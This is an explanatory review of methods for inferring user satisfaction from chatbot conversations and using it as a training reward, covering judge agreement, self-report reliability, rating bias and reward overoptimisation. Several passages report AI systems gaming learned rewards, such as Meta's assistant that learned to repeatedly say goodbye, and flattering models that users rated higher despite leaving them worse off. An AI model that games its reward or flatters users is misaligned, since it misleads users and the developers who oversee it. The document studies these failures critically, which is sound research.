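Nam and colleagues inferred satisfaction from the user's next message in their study of developers at Google. Their AI judge matched the settled human label for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. The judge often classified pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers had a model extract the words the developer had written and gave the judge only those.

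The judge labelled about 7% of turns negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The rest opened a conversation, so they had no earlier answer to react to. If the judge's 75% accuracy on neutral messages means that a quarter of the messages it labelled neutral did express sentiment, it missed more feedback than it found.

The developers themselves provided little evidence to check the judge against. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative sentiment label, and the two were significantly associated in those turns. Developers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15. Many things besides satisfaction affect whether a developer returns to a tool, so even a perfect measure of satisfaction might not predict well who returns.

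*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) examines the course of whole conversations rather than single messages. It uses about 2,100 conversations that users had rated from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". Its method, TRACE, represents each turn as an embedding and measures how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal, how much the assistant repeats itself, how abruptly the topic changes and how long each side takes.

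In tests on users whose conversations were not in its training data, TRACE picked the higher-rated of two conversations 68.2% of the time. An AI judge that read the full transcripts did so 70.0% of the time, and a model that combined the two reached 80.2%.

The combination worked because the two methods made different mistakes. They chose different conversations in 38.7% of pairs, compared with about 43% if their errors had been independent. Adding a second AI judge that reads the same transcript would probably help much less, because it would likely misread the same polite or sarcastic users.

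The best evidence also depended on the task. TRACE did better than the AI judge on brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), where users may enjoy a conversation without saying so. The judge did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where users tend to be more explicit. A conversation drifting from its original goal was a bad sign in troubleshooting but not in creative work.

TRACE is only partly independent of what people say, because its embeddings are calculated from the words, although Gooding and Grefenstette describe it as independent. Some of its measurements also need a description of the user's goal, which participants wrote for the study but a product's logs would rarely contain.

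### Why agreement varies so much

*CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest agreement between annotators in this field. GPT-4 was given conversations from two collections, about tasks such as booking a hotel, and rewrote the system's last reply to make a satisfied user dissatisfied or the reverse. Two annotators then labelled a mix of original and rewritten conversations as satisfying or dissatisfying. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for one collection and 0.86 for the other.

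The cues in these conversations were explicit. The study counts a user as dissatisfied if the system fails to understand or fulfil the request, and a reader can usually check this in the text. GPT-4 was also meant to make the failures obvious. It is much easier to tell whether a system booked the wrong hotel than whether a programmer is annoyed.

Rewriting the replies also made the "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" labels more evenly balanced, which raises kappa even if labellers are no more accurate. Suppose two labellers each misread 4.2% of conversations at random. Their kappa is 0.84 if half the users are dissatisfied, but 0.50 if only 5% are, as in the original data. They agree on 92% of conversations in both cases, but the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 84%.

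Imbalance can also give a useless model a high score. A BERT model trained on one of the original collections scored 95.3% on the original test conversations, but 3.5% on those where GPT-4 had successfully reversed the user's satisfaction. A model that always answered "satisfied" would get exactly the same scores. Zephyr, a small language model that had seen only two labelled examples, scored 74% and 89% on the same two sets.

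Researchers don't agree on what the labels mean. The data in *CAUSE* is based on a five-point scale, where a 3 means "normal" and counts as satisfied. In one collection, 89% of the turns are rated 3. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) counts a 3 as dissatisfied. A developer who merged the two datasets without noticing the difference would give opposite labels to many similar answers.

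Agreement is also high when labellers look for particular words. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), human reviewers who relied partly on expressions of praise, thanks and complaint matched an AI judge's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) also prompts an AI judge to look for gratitude and frustration, among other cues. Such instructions, like the rulebook that counted any thanks as satisfaction, can raise agreement without making labels more accurate.

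Agreement falls when the most visible cues are missing. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers read pairs of conversations and chose the one the user would find more satisfying, ignoring whether the task had succeeded. Two workers agreed with a kappa of only 0.19, or 0.30 without ties. AI judges agreed with the workers more than the workers agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.34, or 0.53 without ties. If the workers' errors were random, a perfect judge would score roughly 0.55 without ties (the square root of 0.30), close to the AI judges' 0.53. But the AI judges could also have reached that score by sharing some of the workers' errors.

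*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings made from inside and outside a conversation. It tested AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser for simulated users. An AI model played each user, asked for help in character and rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. A separate copy of the same model and two people rated the result from outside the conversation. The people agreed better with the outside judge (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44). They agreed better still with an AI judge on the factual question of whether the agent had met each requirement of the task (0.72 and 0.75).

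This shows that two copies of one model, one acting as a simulated user and the other as an outside judge, can give quite different ratings depending on their role and instructions. It doesn't show how well observers read people, because nobody has shown that a simulated user has real feelings. People agreed more with the outside judge's ratings, but those ratings were less informative about success. On tasks that required an action, such as sending an email, they distinguished success from failure with an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the simulated user's ratings.

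Raters can also agree closely about satisfaction when it is only weakly related to whether the assistant did its job. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users. Their agreement on satisfaction was high (alpha = 0.79), and two AI judges agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with one another. But the correlation between satisfaction and task success was no more than 0.17 in either direction.

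| Source | Whose labels were compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | Two annotators | Satisfaction, with many replies rewritten to reverse it | Kappa 0.84 and 0.86 |
| *GAUGE* | Three raters | Satisfaction in 150 conversations | Alpha 0.79 |
| Park and colleagues | Annotators and users | Satisfaction with Alexa's answer | Kappa 0.79 |
| Nam and colleagues | Two researchers | Sentiment of developers' messages | Kappa 0.72 |
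| Hong and colleagues | Three experts and users | Likes and dislikes, before the next message | Kappa 0.32 to 0.48, calculated from accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Two annotators and a simulated user | Satisfaction from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.37 and 0.44 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Two crowd workers | Which of two conversations was more satisfying | Kappa 0.19 |

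Annotator training and the selection of turns explain some of the remaining differences. Amazon's annotators followed detailed guidelines and calibrated their standards with one another, whereas the experts in UXBench had no practice examples. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 turns from each category of sentiment, so clear praise and complaints were much more common in their sample than in the logs. Amazon left out the 36.5% of turns without a yes or no from the user, and those users' satisfaction may have been the hardest to infer.

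The timing of the label matters too. When the browser agents failed at a task that required an action, the simulated users' average satisfaction fell from 3.55 when the agent reported back to 2.39 once they had seen what had changed on the website. A programmer who types "great, thanks a lot" before running the test may mean it, but feel differently once the test fails.

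## Whether users' own reports are a better standard

Much of the evidence that observers make the same mistakes comes from comparing their labels with people's own reports. If those reports are poor measures of what people feel, observers may be more accurate than the comparison suggests.

How good users' reports are as a standard depends on what a developer wants a reward model to track. It could be what the user felt at the time, what the user would say on reflection, or whether the answer served the user. These can differ, as when a programmer is pleased with a repair until a test fails, but may still end the day better off because the new error exposed a deeper fault.

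### How consistently people report feelings

If someone answers the same question differently a week later, the answer may have been careless or the feeling may have changed. To separate the two, Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues repeated a question about an emotion within the same short survey (*Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, 2022). They also asked again after a short delay and estimated how much the answers would have differed with no delay. Error made up about 27% of the variation in people's ratings.

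A single report would then have a reliability of about 0.73, so even a perfect observer's ratings would correlate with such reports at only about 0.85 (the square root of 0.73). But error of this size explains little of the mismatch between observers and users. In Labat and colleagues' customer-service chats, the estimated limit on how well observers could track customers' feelings was 0.27, assuming the customers' reports contained no random error. With a reliability of 0.73, the limit would rise only to 0.31.

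Over longer periods, people's reports also change because their lives change. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The women's answers in the two interviews had a correlation of 0.64 for the balance of positive and negative feelings and 0.59 for life satisfaction.

A person's single answers are less stable than scores that combine many answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered 44 personality questions twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their exact answer 58% of the time, but trait scores calculated from those answers correlated at 0.88 between the two sessions. A thumbs-up is a single answer, so it is probably a noisy measure of one reaction, even if a user's average over many ratings is stable.

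### Feelings in the moment and in memory

Users who fill in a satisfaction survey at the end of the month have to remember how they felt. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* summarises Robinson and Clore's theory that people can recall particular episodes when they look back over a day, but rely more on general beliefs when they look back over several weeks. A monthly survey may therefore reveal more about a user's general opinion of a product than about their reactions to its answers.

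Memory doesn't distort feelings in a consistent direction. In *Memorable meals*, people rated their happiness with what they ate at an average of 80.4 during meals over eight days. They remembered it as 75.4 right after the eight days and as 79.3 four weeks later. More often, people remember their feelings as stronger than they reported at the time, but *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* lists studies that found this only for positive feelings, only for negative ones, or not at all. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* reports that the exaggeration is typically greater for negative emotions.

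That difference could change how a reward model ranks assistants. Suppose one assistant is usually excellent but occasionally deletes a file, and another is always mediocre. Ratings given after each answer might favour the first, while a monthly survey might favour the second because users vividly remember the deleted file. Neither ranking is wrong, since how users feel at the time can differ from how they feel looking back.

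### Who presses the button

Hong and colleagues describe likes and dislikes as reliable but sparse. They are less reliable as a picture of all users, because the few people who respond are unlikely to be typical. In the logs that Nam and colleagues studied, only about 2% of conversations had any thumbs rating. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that more expressive people give a disproportionate share of explicit feedback, and that users are more reluctant to give it in complex tasks than in media and entertainment.

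Asking users for a rating helps, but many may not give one. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs that asked users for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end. Users rated 16.7% of about 30,000 conversations. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so people probably responded mainly when they felt strongly.

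Suppose a share *q* of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to leave a rating. Then

share of ratings that are positive = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)).

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of feedback was positive but the estimated true satisfaction rate was 83%. If these figures are right, dissatisfied users would have been about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

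Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The uncorrected average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with rough information about how often users press each button came within 4 to 13 points, but without that information every version was off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of satisfaction and willingness to rate produce the same counts. The researchers say a company can get the information it needs from its own feedback channel, but if it sees many thumbs-down, it can't tell from the counts alone whether many users were unhappy or unhappy users were especially likely to respond.

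If *k* is the same for every answer, the answer that satisfies more users still gets a higher share of positive ratings, so a reward model can rank answers correctly. But *k* may vary. Suppose answer A satisfies 80% of users and contains an error that makes dissatisfied users four times as likely to rate it. Answer B satisfies 70% and is dull, so everyone is equally likely to rate it. A gets 50% positive ratings and B gets 70%, even though A satisfies more users. Developers also can't assume that ratings overrepresent complaints, since Lin and colleagues found that thumbs ratings of Bing Copilot were more positive than the feedback in users' messages.

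### Expectations and correctness

Users' ratings also depend on what they expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page that described their model either accurately, as a more capable model or as a less capable one. They then tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job and invented funny acronyms.

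Before using the model, people who expected it to be more capable rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected it to be less capable rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The model's real capability significantly affected the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, but how the model was described did not.

Morabito and colleagues then used two questionnaires to examine what predicted changes in people's opinions of the model. Whether the model had met expectations was a strong predictor (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), but the quality of the work was not (−0.01 and 0.11).

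These results don't quite show that users' ratings are unrelated to performance. The coefficients describe how users' opinions of a whole model changed during a session, not how they rated particular answers. The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as weakly as the raters' scores correlated with each other. Noise of that size could make a true coefficient of 0.20 look like 0.11, but it could hardly make a strong effect look like −0.01.

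Users' expectations matter most when a developer compares ratings from different products. Within one product, everyone sees the same model name, so expectations should affect the ranking of answers less. They could still mislead a developer who compares ratings from before and after a heavily advertised launch.

Users can also be satisfied with an answer because they haven't noticed that it is wrong. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) reports a study in which programmers used GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical-records program met legal requirements for privacy and security. The programmers agreed with 91–94% of Copilot's conclusions. But measured against two experts' answers, Copilot's F1 score was only 0.38 for judging whether the program met each requirement and 0.20 for locating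 the relevant code. In one case, Copilot cited code for resetting passwords as evidence that the program had procedures for creating them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

The researchers also used PARADISE, a regression method from 1997, to see which of 21 conversation features predicted satisfaction. Programmers were less satisfied when Copilot's replies were long and more satisfied when it took the initiative. They were also less satisfied when more of its turns supplied information, but that count was almost perfectly correlated with the number of turns, so they may have disliked long conversations instead. Task success did not predict satisfaction.

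This last result is weak evidence that success doesn't matter. The regression used only 32 conversations, so it would have detected a true correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time, and success was the last feature the researchers eliminated (p = 0.134). The programmers' agreement with wrong conclusions is better evidence. Their ratings were a poor guide to whether Copilot was right, though they may well have reported satisfaction accurately.

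### Satisfaction before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured satisfaction twice. They asked 200 people to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, using a chatbot that could see product details hidden from the shopper. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated its service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

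Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on simulated ratings given right after a conversation, and the other half used one trained on simulated ratings given after the outcome.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
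| Benefit from the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Shoppers gave the two chatbots equally good immediate ratings, although one left its users much worse off. The difference in outcomes may not be the same size for real purchases, because the participants were shopping to meet an assigned requirement. Later ratings can also be misleading, because users may blame good advice for bad luck.

Asking users later doesn't help if they never discover the harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to an AI model about their personal conflicts. A flattering model left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated that model higher in quality and more trustworthy. People who have become more certain they were right have little reason to lower their rating later.

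*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, which they often said they regretted. The data covers only people who chose to rate, and it can't show how they would have rated a better answer.

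People can also enjoy using an AI repeatedly without benefiting from it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI models that sought a relationship with the user to models that avoided one. The relationship-seeking models improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more, but this advantage faded over repeated sessions, and the models did not improve long-term wellbeing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked a flattering AI because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. People who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with such an AI became less satisfied with their real-world interactions.

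To find out whether an answer helped the user, a developer therefore needs either evidence of the outcome, such as whether the test passed, or a separate judgement of whether the user's complaint was fair.

### The case for taking the user's word

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* argues that self-report is the natural way to measure something subjective, though researchers must still test its reliability and validity. If a user reports being annoyed and five observers think the reply sounds cheerful, it would be odd to trust the observers over the user. Heart-rate data would not justify overruling the user either, because researchers learn what such signals mean largely by comparing them with what people say they feel.

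This is a good reason to prefer a user's report to an observer's, but it doesn't make every rating accurate. People press the wrong button, interpret scales differently and give generous ratings out of politeness. Users can also know how they feel and still be wrong about the facts. The programmers who approved of the password code knew whether they were satisfied, but they were wrong about the code. Likewise, a shopper who rated a chatbot 4 and later 2 may have reported both feelings correctly.

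### Measuring the limit of a set of labels

If the aim is to track feelings, a developer can use self-reports to estimate how accurate observers' labels could be at best. Ferreira and colleagues collected some of the data this requires. They chose 100 conversations that users had rated, 20 for each rating from 1 to 5, and had three observers rate the transcripts from the user's point of view. The observers' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users'.

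The observers must have ranked the conversations differently from the users, either because they misread them or because the users' ratings were noisy. Ferreira and colleagues instead attribute the gap to stricter observers, who gave an average of 2.7 compared with the users' 3.4. But uniform strictness would not lower a rank correlation, and the observers were only slightly stricter. The 3.4 is the average for all rated conversations, and in a sample with equal numbers of each rating, the users' average must be 3.0. To separate misreading from noise, the researchers would have needed some users to rate the same conversation twice.

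A fuller study would have three steps:

1. Pick conversations at random and ask the users how satisfied they are with an answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. The question should come just after their next message, so that it doesn't change what they write.
2. Ask a random quarter of those who respond again a few minutes later, in slightly different words.
3. Have three observers rate each conversation independently, without seeing the user's rating.

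Suppose 2,000 users respond, 500 of them respond twice, and the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two observers of the same conversation | 0.50 |
| Two reports by the same user | 0.64 |
| One observer and one report | 0.40 |

Spearman's attenuation formula corrects the 0.40 for random error in the users' reports:

observer's correlation with the feeling = 0.40 / √0.64 = 0.50.

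The feeling then accounts for 0.50², or 25%, of the variance in one observer's ratings. Two observers have 50% of their variance in common, so the other 25% must be shared error, and the remaining 50% is independent error. The limit for the average of unlimited observers is

0.50 / √0.50 = 0.71.

Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.57, and the developer would attribute some of the users' inconsistency to the observers. In this example, the average of five observers would correlate with the feeling at 0.65, and a single report from the user at 0.80. Even with more observers, their average would correlate with the feeling less strongly than the user's single report.

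The estimate of 0.71 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.08. With a tenth as many users, the margin would be about 0.24, too wide to be of much use.

The estimated limit depends heavily on when the developer asks the second question. If users remember and repeat their first answer, the correlation between their reports might be 0.80, and the estimate would fall to 0.63. If the developer waits until some users' feelings have changed, the correlation might be 0.40, and the estimate would rise to 0.89. Dejonckheere and colleagues' method would help, because it estimates the result for no delay.

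Repeating the question doesn't reveal errors that users make consistently, so someone who gives every answer a 9 will look perfectly reliable. Asking the same people about several answers and comparing each rating with that person's average would remove most of this bias. Politeness is harder to correct for, because a polite user may both overstate their satisfaction and write a friendly message. Observers who read the message could then match the inflated rating without judging the user's feelings correctly, which would make the estimated limit too high.

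Many users will also ignore the question. The developer could pay a random group to answer and check whether their ratings differ from those of unpaid users. If they do, the users who ignored the question would probably have given different ratings from those who answered it.

A single limit for the whole dataset can hide errors that reverse a ranking, such as the missed sarcasm that made a broken repair look better than a vague explanation. The developer should therefore also compare users' and observers' average ratings for each kind of answer. Random errors in users' reports largely cancel out in these averages, so the comparison needs no correction for unreliability.

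### Spending a fixed labelling budget

For training, a company that can afford 10,000 observer labels usually does better to label 10,000 conversations once than to label fewer conversations several times. With the invented figures above, five labels on each of 2,000 conversations would estimate the average rating for a kind of answer no more precisely than one label on each of 3,333 conversations, which takes a third as many labels.

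Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, cite earlier advice to collect single labels for training data, but reach a different conclusion about test data. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, including ratings of how toxic or offensive messages were. They then simulated a good AI model and a slightly worse one, and checked how the numbers of items and ratings affected a test's ability to distinguish the two.

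The best way to divide the budget between items and ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. If the score was the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, fewer items with more ratings each worked better, sometimes as many as 100 per item. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 ratings per item. If the score was the number of items on which each model came closer to people's average rating, more items worked better. A developer who wants a reward model to predict how satisfied users are should therefore buy more ratings per test item than one who only wants to know which of two models is right more often.

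In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), outsiders rated users' satisfaction with systems that recommend products. Pooling their ratings raised reliability from 0.30 for one rater to 0.69. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that improvement takes about five raters.

Homan and colleagues treat people's ratings as the truth, so following their advice would not expose errors that observers share. A company that already has three observers for each test conversation would probably learn more by paying some of the users to say how they felt.

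## What happens when an AI system is optimised for such a reward

A reward model can predict users' reactions well and still be a bad target for training. Han and colleagues' model accurately predicted changes in Love reactions across ten versions of Meta's assistant, but nobody had trained those versions to earn them. When the researchers trained new versions partly on the model's scores, the one trained hardest began ending conversations for no reason. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the assistant kept saying goodbye.

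Users often leave a Love reaction as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Scoring farewells highly therefore made the reward model's predictions more accurate, but optimising the assistant for those scores taught it to say goodbye.

A labelling error can do this kind of damage only if the reward model can learn it. Random misreadings average out, so the assistant can't exploit them. Errors that observers share usually depend on something in the conversation, such as an answer that invites polite thanks. The reward model learns to score such answers too highly, and training makes them more common. Noise-robust preference losses correct for random flips in the labels but don't remove this bias.

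### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Suppose the learned reward for a response is

reward = true satisfaction + "looks satisfied",

where the second part is the extra credit for responses that make users seem happier than they are. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and correlates with true satisfaction at 0.71.

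An assistant writes 16 responses to a request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the reward of the chosen response is about 2.50 points above average (1.77 × 1.41). Half of that increase is greater user satisfaction and half is error in the guessed labels, so each rises by about 1.25 of its own standard deviations. A perfect reward would have raised satisfaction by 1.77 standard deviations.

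With an error of this kind, choosing from more responses always helps. It no longer always helps if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose another reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly, but the remaining 1% contain a trick, such as an effusive farewell, that adds an enormous bonus to their scores. The bonuses vary so much that the response with the largest one is chosen regardless of how good it is. The table shows how much choosing the best-scoring response raises true satisfaction, in standard deviations.

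| Responses to choose from | Perfect reward | Bell-curve error | Rare, enormous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

Given two random responses, the model with rare errors picks the more satisfying one 99% of the time, compared with 75% for the model with bell-curve errors. But with 500 responses to choose from, the more accurate model is almost useless, because at least one response nearly always contains the trick. The accuracy of a trained judge like the one tested on UXBench therefore doesn't show how well it would work as a reward.

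The error can also be negatively correlated with satisfaction. For example, an answer that hides a failed repair may earn more thanks but serve the user worse. If the correlation is −0.5 and the error and satisfaction have equal standard deviations, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises satisfaction by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 if they were uncorrelated. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of satisfaction, the gain is zero. If it is larger still, choosing from more responses leaves users less satisfied.

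A developer could detect such a reward by comparing it with users' own reports, provided that the two conflict in ordinary conversations. The conflict may appear only among the highest-scoring responses, which are rare in any test set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as the central difficulty. A reward can be accurate on average, but optimisation concentrates on the responses whose scores are much too high. Repeated training is riskier than choosing the best response once, because each round makes these overrated responses more common in the next. Han and colleagues chose the best of only four responses at a time, but did so for about 10,000 training steps.

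### How far to push

Scaling laws for this problem describe how quickly the benefit of optimisation runs out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised assistants against the imitations. They measured how far each assistant had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the assistant's answers are unchanged and grows as they move away from their original values. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of at most about 1.8.

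If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The score rises, peaks and falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55. The learned reward overstates the improvement throughout.

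Developers often penalise an assistant for diverging from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty let the assistant reach a higher learned reward at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty can stop an assistant from diverging too far, but it doesn't make the learned reward a better guide within that limit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the number of preference labels to the scaling law. Its formula explains 97–99% of the variation in its experiments, in which reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a gold model with 70 billion. With more labels, a developer can optimise further before performance levels off or falls. But because the labels came from the gold model, they contained none of the shared error that extra labels can't remove.

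Han and colleagues controlled the amount of optimisation by changing the weight on the Love reward, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

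The moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, though the researchers saw no repeated farewells from it and considered it a healthy compromise. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Lowering the weight reduced the problem without removing it, and about two-thirds of the extra Love reactions were lost.

Meta had a similar experience with a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions that the company developed between January 2024 and April 2025 to increase users' engagement. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. But in live tests, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored version 12 higher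 in only 43.7%.

The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Those thresholds come from one failure and a few successes with one product, so other companies shouldn't simply copy them. Comparing two reward models is more widely useful, as long as their training data differ enough that they don't make the same errors.

The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes, but found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users tended to save the thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The share of positive reactions varied between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play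 and image requests, so a model could score well by recognising the type. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest response.

The developers kept two of these models to help rank candidate responses, then trained the chatbot to imitate the best ones. This limits the damage because the ranking covers only responses the chatbot already writes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to predict several behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. If a trick raises one of them, the developer can identify it and count it against the response.

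### Mixed results from implicit feedback

Peng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that rewards based on users' messages can be useful. They used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 20,000 requests. The model wrote eight responses to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. They call this online training because the model writes the responses as it learns. For comparison, they ran the same training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and also tested an offline version of their own method, which used four responses per request, written in advance.

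| Benchmark | Before training | WildReward, offline | ArmoRM, online | WildReward, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
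| Arena Hard (open-ended requests) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |

The largest gains were on the two benchmarks of open-ended requests, which AI judges score. Those judges may share some of the reward model's errors. The maths results are more convincing because the answers are either right or wrong. However, ArmoRM produced much of the same gain on the easier maths test. None of the benchmarks recorded whether users were satisfied. The training was short, and Peng and colleagues did not attempt full reinforcement learning, so the results don't show where the gains would have stopped.

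Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Two of them labelled feedback in about 54 conversations. Their agreement was high for this field, with kappas of 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback and 0.60 for finer categories. The team then trained two models to make praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response. The feedback came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations with people who were mostly testing chatbots.

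| Model | Source of feedback | MT-Bench, before and after | WildBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | LMSYS | 6.09, 6.09 | 26.0, 21.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | WildChat | 6.09, 6.15 | 26.0, 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B | LMSYS | 3.09, 3.88 | −19.0, −18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | WildChat | 3.09, 5.08 | −19.0, 11.7 |

On WildBench, the harder test, Mistral improved and Vicuna got worse. Both models gained far more when they imitated fresh answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to randomly chosen requests. Choosing requests whose original answers had drawn complaints did not give better results than choosing at random.

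We can learn little from these results about how useful labels with a kappa of 0.74 would be, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels. When it labelled every turn of a conversation, it matched the human three-way labels only 55% of the time. But some of the trouble would have remained even with perfect labels. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, and users praised it to encourage it to do something harmful. These users were probably satisfied, so a correct label would reward the harmful answer. Feedback from WildChat, where people had more ordinary needs, gave better results in all four comparisons.

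### Leaving out ambiguous messages

Both Peng and colleagues' judge and the one in a larger study of coding work defaulted to "neutral" when a message was ambiguous. This keeps developers from training on arbitrary guesses. If the judge can't tell whether "great, thanks a lot" is sarcastic, the message counts neither for nor against the response. But if the judge misses the ambiguity and labels a sarcastic message as positive, the error stays in the data.

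Abstaining can also introduce bias. Suppose answer A leaves 40 of 100 users dissatisfied, and 20 of those 40 write ambiguous replies. Answer B leaves 30 of 100 dissatisfied, and all other replies to both answers are clear. After dropping the ambiguous replies, the developer sees 20 complaints among 80 replies to A (25%) and 30 among 100 replies to B (30%), so A looks better.

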